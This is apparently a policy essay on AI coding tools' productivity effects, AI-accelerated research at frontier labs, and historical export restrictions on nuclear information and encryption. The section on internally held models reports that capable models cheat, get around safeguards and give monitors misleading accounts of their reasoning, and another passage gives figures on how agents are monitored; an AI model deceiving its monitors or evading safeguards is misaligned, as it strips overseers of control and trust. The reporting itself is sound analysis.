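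The company benefits if managers worry about such things, and its comparison has no control group, so the figures also reflect anything else that changed over the two years. Some of them are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%. If teams stayed about the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, far less than the reported 243%. Perhaps the figures come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with very few incidents pull up the average. I trust the direction of the changes more than their size.

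A third source, JetBrains, sells code editors and an AI assistant. Its researchers, with colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared two years of editor logs from 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. Developers in an accompanying survey reported higher productivity and little other change, so they may not notice the extra rework. Faros AI found the same rise in deletion but notes that it could equally come from teams clearing out old code.

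### What agents do to the other 70%

The ceiling of 1.43 assumes that everything except writing takes as long as it did before. Agents have begun to make some of that other work faster and some of it slower.

In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work unsupervised raised commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%, because they prepare and submit the whole change themselves. Faros AI found that agents reviewed a quarter of all pull requests, up from none in the data for its 2025 report. Microsoft engineers described handing documentation, repetitive tests and prototypes to agents. One would start an agent, then review other people's changes or attend meetings while it worked.

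If agents cut the 30 hours of writing code in the 100-hour project to 3 and make the other 70 hours of work go 1.5 times faster, the total falls to about 50 hours. If the writing still shrinks to 3 hours but reading and correcting the agent's code makes the rest take 39% longer, the total is back to about 100 hours. The developers in METR's first trial took longer overall with AI tools than without them.

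The firm that nearly doubled its output exceeded even the 1.54 ceiling, after handing much of its reviewing to machines. Some of that increase is a real speed-up of the 70%, and some comes from people checking less, which counts as a gain only if the faults they would have caught never turn up.

How much more of the job agents can take over depends on what the remaining work requires. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, finds that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can clear the later bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Deciding what a customer needs, or understanding why a ten-year-old system works the way it does, depends almost entirely on that knowledge.

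### Has any country pulled ahead?

The best evidence on differences between countries is still the count of AI-written Python functions on GitHub by Daniotti and colleagues, which *Science* published in final form in 2026. At the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of the functions by American programmers, a little under a quarter in Germany and France, about a fifth in India, roughly 15% in Russia and roughly 12% in China. They describe the American lead as shrinking. They also raised their estimate of what AI added to American output from 2.4% to 3.6%. Using the wage bill in their first version, that is an increase from $14.4 billion to $21.6 billion a year.

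If the gain is proportional to use, China's 12% use would have brought it a gain of about 1.5%. The United States would then have gained about two percentage points more programming output than China by using AI more, worth roughly $8 billion to $13 billion a year on the American wage bill. The true gap may be smaller, because the count leaves out China's Gitee. The estimated advantage is very small relative to either economy. It is also based on a count of contributions, a measure near the top of Demirer and colleagues' table, where gains are large and don't all carry through to releases.

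Who uses the tools may matter as much as how many people use them. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers had AI write 37% of their code and experienced ones 27%, yet only the experienced ones produced more. On that evidence, a country with many senior programmers would gain most from the same tool. But in the company studies, He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority, and the more junior engineers at Microsoft gained more than mid-level ones. The Microsoft agents were more capable than anything in the GitHub count, so newer tools may let beginners gain too.

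Nobody has published a comparable count by country for the period since agents took over whole tasks. The Microsoft result allows a rough guess at what agents could add, because its engineers already had an AI assistant in their editors. Among Demirer and colleagues' users of supervised agents, the rise in releases was a little under a third of the rise in pull requests. If Microsoft's 24% gain shrank by the same proportion, releases would rise by about 7%. Across the whole American programming workforce, that would be worth $30 billion to $45 billion a year, or $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion a month. A rival with a workforce of the same size that had editor assistants but no agents of its own would forgo about that much.

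That guess assumes that every programmer gains as much as Microsoft's first volunteers, but programmers with access to an agent may not use it. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it. Between Faros AI's 2025 and 2026 datasets, the share of developers who used an AI tool each week rose from 40% to 60%, while the share with a licence stayed flat. The two datasets cover different companies, but Faros AI attributes the rise to firms spending the year getting people to use tools they had already paid for.

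## AI companies' use of their own coding models

Engineers at companies that make coding agents use them to build the next agent, so any time the agents save can speed up their own development. Anthropic has published several measures of how far this has progressed, and in 2026 it let METR's staff examine the evidence from inside the company.

### What Anthropic's figures count

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the share at over 80% in May. The figure measures who wrote the code and excludes the time engineers spend on instructions and checking, so an engineer who spends a whole day reviewing a change Claude wrote adds nothing to the human share.

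Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people still wrote 10% of that code, each engineer would be typing more than 4.5 times as much as in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing. Either Claude's share of the lines is nearer 98%, or the figures for Claude's share and for code per engineer measure different things.

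In June, Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which it thought almost certainly overstated the true gain, according to the news site Tokenfeed. The 130 employees it surveyed estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower. If the June and October figures share a baseline, code per engineer grew more than fivefold between those months. No estimate of the company's research progress has grown nearly as fast.

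A post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa and the replies to it on LessWrong help explain the difference. If coding takes half of engineers' time and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, instant coding can at most double their output. An 8-fold or 45-fold rise in code output therefore means much of the new code gets less thought per line, or engineers write things they would once have skipped. One reply describes a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

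The third figure measures research directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research institute Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy, the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

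On this scale, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude grades Claude, and the copy doing the grading may share the other's blind spots. The index also measures who leads a task, which is weak evidence of how much sooner the task gets done.

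Human supervision is fairly limited. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made in August. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people review only the 50 or so most urgent.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A model's capability depends on its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it) and on methods that get more out of each calculation. Researchers find better methods by thinking of an idea, writing code to test it, running the experiment and deciding what to try next. A better coding model speeds up the coding and helps with some of the other steps, so researchers find better methods sooner and can use them to build still better coding models.

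How much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress is a matter of dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in stages. If methods supplied a share s of past progress and growing compute supplied the rest, then doubling the overall pace without extra compute requires methods to improve

(1 + s) ÷ s

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if s is two-thirds and 3 times if s is a half, which matches Cotra's range. Cotra then widens it to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

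pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour required rises, perhaps to ten times the original amount. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from their internal models.

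Other estimates of the increase in labour needed to double progress range from 5-fold to 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5-fold, and attributes a figure of about 8-fold to a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Anthropic thought the uplift would have to be about ten times what it observed, or roughly 40-fold. A company whose staff worked four times as fast would be close to doubling its progress on Redwood's estimate but far from it on Anthropic's.

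The size of the uplift is also hard to measure. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside analysis from earlier in the year, estimated that AI made engineering only 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower for reasons similar to Cotra's. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and methods account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

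### METR's assessment from inside the company

METR gathered better evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

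METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

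METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found that AI mainly speeds up researchers. AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

These are the best independent figures available, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

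Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold, and the company wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees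 with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

METR's figures give a government considering a restriction an upper limit on how much progress a rival laboratory could lose. If Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. In a year, an otherwise equal laboratory without AI help would fall behind by nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. Any actual rival has its own models or open-weight ones, so it would lose only a fraction of that if denied Claude.

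### Compute, experiments and judgement

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second and might sustain 40% of that rate in training. At the sustained rate, 10^26 calculations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Many companies and several governments could assemble that many chips.

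A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more resources.

Even if better methods account for most AI progress, compute still matters because researchers need it to discover those methods as well as to train the final model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Under Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute makes discovery 3.2 times as fast, and twenty times the labour makes it only 4.5 times as fast. If labour could not substitute for experiments at all, extra labour would add nothing once the chips were fully used.

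Agents also compete with experiments for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Machine labour is therefore growing faster than the compute available to test its ideas, which should lead to diminishing returns, but METR has not seen them yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) Mowshowitz had expected a result like this and thinks METR should have too.

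OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers still set priorities and judge which results are worth following up. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

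Judgement may not hold progress back for long. An Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The experiment did not test the harder task of choosing a research programme that produces good results a year later. Anthropic also describes a scenario, covered by The Decoder, in which AI takes over the whole process and only compute limits the pace.

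Cotra's straightforward extrapolation of a compounding speed-up reaches superintelligence within a year. It depends on AI continuing to replace enough human labour to more than offset diminishing returns and the shortage of experiments. One year of acceleration at one company, measured on an index with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is not enough evidence to show whether it will.

### Models the companies keep inside

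In December, Kaplan published a chart that includes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models make the acceleration in progress visible, while someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

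A gap of a few months puts outsiders further behind when progress is faster. By December, Anthropic had had access to the August model for about four months. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, four months of work produces nearly eight months' worth of progress.

The companies say they hold models back for safety reasons. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Because trial-and-error training rewards high scores, more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting around safeguards. As models improve, they also show less of their reasoning, and some give the people or programs monitoring them a misleading account of it.

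Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Under one version, outsiders would benefit through products in science, mathematics and business but would not have access to the models. Others argue that the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios, which published Mills's report, that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

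Anthropic's reply shows why it is hard to call an internal-only policy a safety restriction, since the policy exempts the company that imposes it. A model that deceives its monitors can do harm while writing the company's training code, which is also the work that adds most to the company's lead. A company acting only on safety grounds would limit its own use too, while one that was hoarding the model would run it at full capacity internally and cite its dangers to customers. The delay to training is a small piece of evidence for the safety motive, but the employees who told Axios they feared executives would put profit first suspect hoarding.

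### Refusing to serve competitors

Companies also restrict how competitors can use the models they sell. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, which covers distillation. Under terms like these, a rival's employees can buy the tools for ordinary office work but not for developing competing models, which is the work that matters most to the rival.

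In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had enforced its terms by revoking OpenAI's access to Claude, after finding that OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety testing.

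Two months earlier, Anthropic had given the coding software maker Windsurf a few days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained its access in July. Claude was no more dangerous in Windsurf's hands in June than in July. The only change was in who would gain from Windsurf's access, so this was hoarding. The exemption for safety testing in the OpenAI case supports the same conclusion.

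*My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most staff at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models as part of a deal that provides Anthropic with computing power. If so, Anthropic is giving some help to a competitor in exchange for the resource its own research needs most.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are harder to classify. The company said they removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might do this to protect its lead, or because it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast to be safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown, which fits the second motive, but the company continues to use the withheld methods itself.

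### Whether company or state gains more

An AI company loses little money by refusing to sell its coding tool to a competing laboratory. Suppose the rival has 3,000 technical staff who would each use $1,000 worth of the tool a month. Refusing them loses $36 million a year in sales. If the tool would have brought the rival's next model forward by a month, refusal is worthwhile whenever that month's delay is worth more than $36 million, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. The company has no such reason to refuse a bank or a hospital, because it loses nothing when they gain from the tool.

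A government weighs these losses differently from a company. When Anthropic denies OpenAI access to its coding models, the United States gains nothing, because one American laboratory is slowing another. It may even lose, since a domestic rival's loss hurts the country much as an ally's does. The government shares the company's interest in restricting access only towards foreign laboratories, chiefly Chinese ones with enough chips to turn faster research into better models. Its motive to restrict their access is strong if METR's estimate is roughly right and the speed-up compounds.

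The internal models and redacted methods would help a foreign laboratory most, and Anthropic and OpenAI already keep these to themselves. A government order against foreign customers would restrict only the released models, which are months behind the internal ones. It would therefore affect the research race less than the value of the lead suggests, but the country would lose as much in sales and goodwill as under any other restriction. A state that cares mainly about the research lead has more to gain from preventing theft of weights and methods.

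The companies' secrecy also limits what the US government knows. Officials who want to know how fast the lead is growing see the same redacted evidence as the public unless a company briefs them or Congress compels disclosure. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

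## Nuclear information and encryption software: two earlier attempts at restriction

The restrictions on coding models are too recent for anyone to know how long they will delay a rival. The United States earlier restricted atomic information, from 1946, and encryption software, in the 1990s. It eventually relented in both cases, and by then it was fairly clear whom each restriction had and had not delayed.

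### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain and the United States merged their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later described the promises that went with the merger. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on full exchange between scientists working on the same parts of the research, with separate arrangements for the design of large plants. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed that military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both chose to end it. In November 1945, Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation".

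The two governments then disagreed about what those words meant. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and was owed help in building plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant reactor designs. In Truman's account in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, the British wanted either American bombs or the data to start making their own, until the United Nations could control the technology.

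The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, became law in August. Section 10 barred exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", which included all data on making atomic weapons, in order to help a foreign country. Section 8 recognised only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved after the Act, which excluded the promises leaders had made to each other at Quebec and Hyde Park.

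On its face, the Act restricted sharing because of danger, since Congress tied sharing to safeguards against destructive use. The fear had some basis. In 1946 Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring that included a British atomic scientist, and American negotiators doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. But Congress made no exemption for Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, while the United States went on making bombs itself. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government blog post, also reports that the Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union, and that American officials did not think it in their interest to help the country most likely to get a bomb next. Towards Britain, then, the Act was mostly hoarding, though the fear of spies was real.

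### What the Act delayed and what it cost

The British government's fact sheet, *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, dates the independent programme from 1947, after the Act, but part of it had begun earlier. A British Academy chronology shows that in December 1945, eight months before the Act, ministers authorised a reactor at Windscale to produce plutonium. The Act removed the hope of a short cut. In October 1946 two economic ministers argued that Britain could not afford the £30 million to £40 million needed for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them, insisting on a bomb with a Union Jack on top. The following January a small committee, which met without the two economic ministers, authorised work on the weapon.

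Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after the Act. Secrecy accounts for only part of that time, because a nearly bankrupt country would have needed years to build the plants even with American drawings. The US Army's wartime project, which had far more money, took just under three years from start to first test. If Britain had received the designs in August 1946 and matched that pace, it would have had a bomb in mid-1949. The Act therefore delayed Britain by about three years at most, and more likely by one or two.

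The Soviet Union, the main US rival, tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had already passed it information, and no later law could undo that. Secrecy therefore delayed an ally longer than it delayed the rival. In the opening section's inequality, w is negative for an ally, so delaying Britain was a loss to the United States unless the restriction also kept secrets from the Soviet Union.

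The 1946 Act lost Washington both trust and uranium. In June 1947 the American ambassador in London reported Bevin's candid remark that people there felt the United States had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). Meanwhile the two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally. According to Arneson, ore piled up in Britain far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. So the Americans reopened talks, and in January 1948 they got most of the available ore in return for exchanges in nine areas of information. They then shared less information than the British had hoped, which Arneson attributed to the Act.

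By 1949 the Americans were ready to offer more, and proposed to set aside American-made bombs for Britain if it curtailed its own programme. The offer would have armed Britain well before 1952, but the British government refused, arguing that a first-class power could not depend on others for such an important weapon. The two sides were still bargaining when Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks.

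Congress loosened the rules in stages, starting with *Public Law 235* (1951), but the main change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. That month the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the President would ask Congress to amend the Act (Hansard, 1957). Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November, and in July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the agreement under which they still cooperate.

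The 1958 amendment, which survives in the U.S. Code under the heading "International cooperation", lets the United States help improve another nation's weapons only if that nation has already made "substantial progress" on its own. This makes some sense as a safety rule, because helping an existing nuclear power does not create a new one. But it also rewarded countries for developing nuclear weapons, which the 1946 Act had been meant to discourage. Britain had been seven years behind the United States with the atomic bomb and was five years behind with the hydrogen bomb, so by 1958 the United States had a much smaller lead to protect.

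### Encryption weak enough to export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. A 1992 arrangement exempted mass-market programs from most of these controls if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the numbers two computers use to agree on a key, which must be much longer to give the same security.

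A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using one $83,000 graphics computer, tested 830,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days. Trying every key would have taken fifteen days. American companies could sell software with 128-bit keys at home, and the same machine would have needed 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long to try every 128-bit key.

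The export controls on encryption were meant to preserve an advantage. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study by American experts, identified two aims: to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which makes eavesdropping harder, and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. The exemptions fit this reading. Anyone in the United States could use encryption of any strength, and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get a licence. So could banks, even foreign ones, because the government wanted a secure financial system. If the government had been concerned only about criminals hiding their messages, it would have had to restrict encryption within the United States too.

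Officials also treated the same encryption programs differently in print and on disk. In 1994 they ruled that a cryptography textbook containing the complete programs could be exported freely, but they required a licence when Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked to export them on a disk.

### PGP, Bernstein and the relaxation of 2000

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their e-mail. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because books could be exported. European volunteers later scanned a printed version of the code to produce a legal international edition.

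As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He challenged the rules in court in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is therefore censorship. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. Bernstein's suit helped to end the controls, although he never won a final ruling. In 2000 a different appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

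Industry had pressed for change for longer. About half of American information technology companies' sales were to foreign customers, and maintaining two versions of a product cost more than selling one, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape offered a strong browser in shops and a weak one as a download, and most Americans took the download because it was easier to get. The National Research Council also described a break-in at a multinational company's support office in China, where intruders copied its files. The rules had hampered encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

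The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the study had found that controls were damaging American industry and had recommended relaxing them quickly. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. This made the government's slightly stronger compromise look little better than 40 bits. From January 2000 companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review.

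The controls did not delay the major powers, which made their own ciphers, or determined individuals, who had PGP. Ordinary foreign users of American software lost the most. Netscape's retail version had 128-bit encryption by early 1996, but foreign users generally could not get the equivalent until 2000, so the delay was about four years at most. The committee called the effect on worldwide use "nontrivial", but pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, so foreign users would have gone without it for some of those four years anyway.

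Foreign substitutes arrived more slowly than critics of the controls suggested. One company's survey counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but the committee read the brochures and manuals of some of the foreign products and found basic mistakes, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. Few foreign companies had built encryption into the word processors and browsers that people already used. This helped intelligence agencies, because most people never install a separate security program.

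### The weak versions left behind

Programmers had built export-grade encryption into the software that secures web connections, and many server operators never switched it off. In 2015, fifteen years after the export rules changed, researchers found two ways to exploit it. One, called FREAK, tricked browsers into accepting a 512-bit key, which an attacker could by then break with about $100 of rented computing.

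The second was Logjam. When a browser opens a secure connection, it tells the server which kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker positioned between them changes that message to ask for the export version. The server replies with a 512-bit prime, the browser accepts it, and both sides build their secret key from it. Most of the computation needed to break such a key depends only on the prime, so the attacker can do it in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this for the most common prime and could then attack 80% of the servers, American and foreign, that still supported this export option.

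### What carries over to hosted coding models

Washington can enforce a restriction on a hosted model much more easily than it could enforce those on nuclear information or encryption software, because the model stays on the provider's machines. British scientists took their atomic knowledge home with them, and encryption software could be copied any number of times from a single disk. The same problems still apply to open-weight models, which can be copied as PGP was, and to researchers, who take their knowledge of methods with them when they change employers.

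Because restrictions on coding tools are easy to enforce, allies also have more to fear from them. The weak encryption that foreigners bought kept working regardless of later US decisions, while a company that relies on an American coding agent could lose access overnight. Allies can build substitutes, as Britain did, but a substitute for a coding model becomes outdated faster. A bomb of 1940s design was still a deterrent in 1952, whereas a coding model several years behind the frontier would be worth little. An ally would therefore have to pay for new generations indefinitely or rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Some allies do have bargaining power, as Britain did with its uranium. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI companies need.

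American promises of access have the same weakness as in 1946. A president can promise an ally continued access, but unless Congress writes that promise into law, a later Congress or president can drop it as easily as Congress dropped the Hyde Park agreement.

The speech argument will probably apply less well to AI coding tools. Bernstein wanted to publish a program. A developer releasing open weights could make the same claim, though courts have yet to decide whether weights count as speech. A company selling remote access does not publish its model, so it would find that argument harder to make.

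Selling foreigners a weaker model is the closest equivalent to export-grade encryption. It is safer in one respect, because the provider can retire a hosted model everywhere on the same day, whereas nobody could remove the 512-bit option from other people's servers. But retiring the model would not fix the code it had already written. If the export model misses security flaws that the domestic one would catch, those flaws stay in the customer's software, and American companies that buy or connect to that software take on the risk too.

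## American limits on Chinese use of coding models

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to sell to Chinese firms, so those firms cannot buy even a weakened export version of the best American coding models. Some Chinese laboratories have tried to catch up by distilling those models and renting American chips abroad, and the two American companies and the US government have acted to restrict both. The sales bans keep the tool from Chinese programmers, while the limits on distillation and chips delay a Chinese substitute and so lengthen m, the number of months until a rival can do without the tool.

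### Company bans

China has long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still build OpenAI's models into their own software through its API. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would start blocking this traffic in July. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with their own models, immediately invited those developers to switch (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI said it was blocking regions it did not support, but gave no specific reason (GZERO Media, *OpenAI blocks access in China*). Its list of supported places also leaves out Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Lu, *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*).

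Blocking users by location does not stop a Chinese company from signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. For example, a Singapore software maker would lose access if a Shanghai company owned a holding company that owned 60% of it. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as the first of its kind by an American AI company. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

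Export law did not require either ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A provider identifies its customers mainly by what they tell it and where their traffic appears to come from, so people can evade a ban by using false identities or buying through a reseller in a permitted country. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state were using its coding agent in the same month that the company tightened its access rule. Such a ban works best against companies that obey contracts, which are the users least likely to do harm.

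### Distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a rival's model lets a company copy some of the results of the rival's research without repeating it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary busy customers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which it said targeted coding and tool use by agents, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, according to the law and policy forum Just Security.

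Collecting answers costs far less than training a large model. At $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the 16 million answers would cost $480,000 if each were 2,000 tokens long. The 2,000-token length is an assumption, and long coding sessions would cost more.

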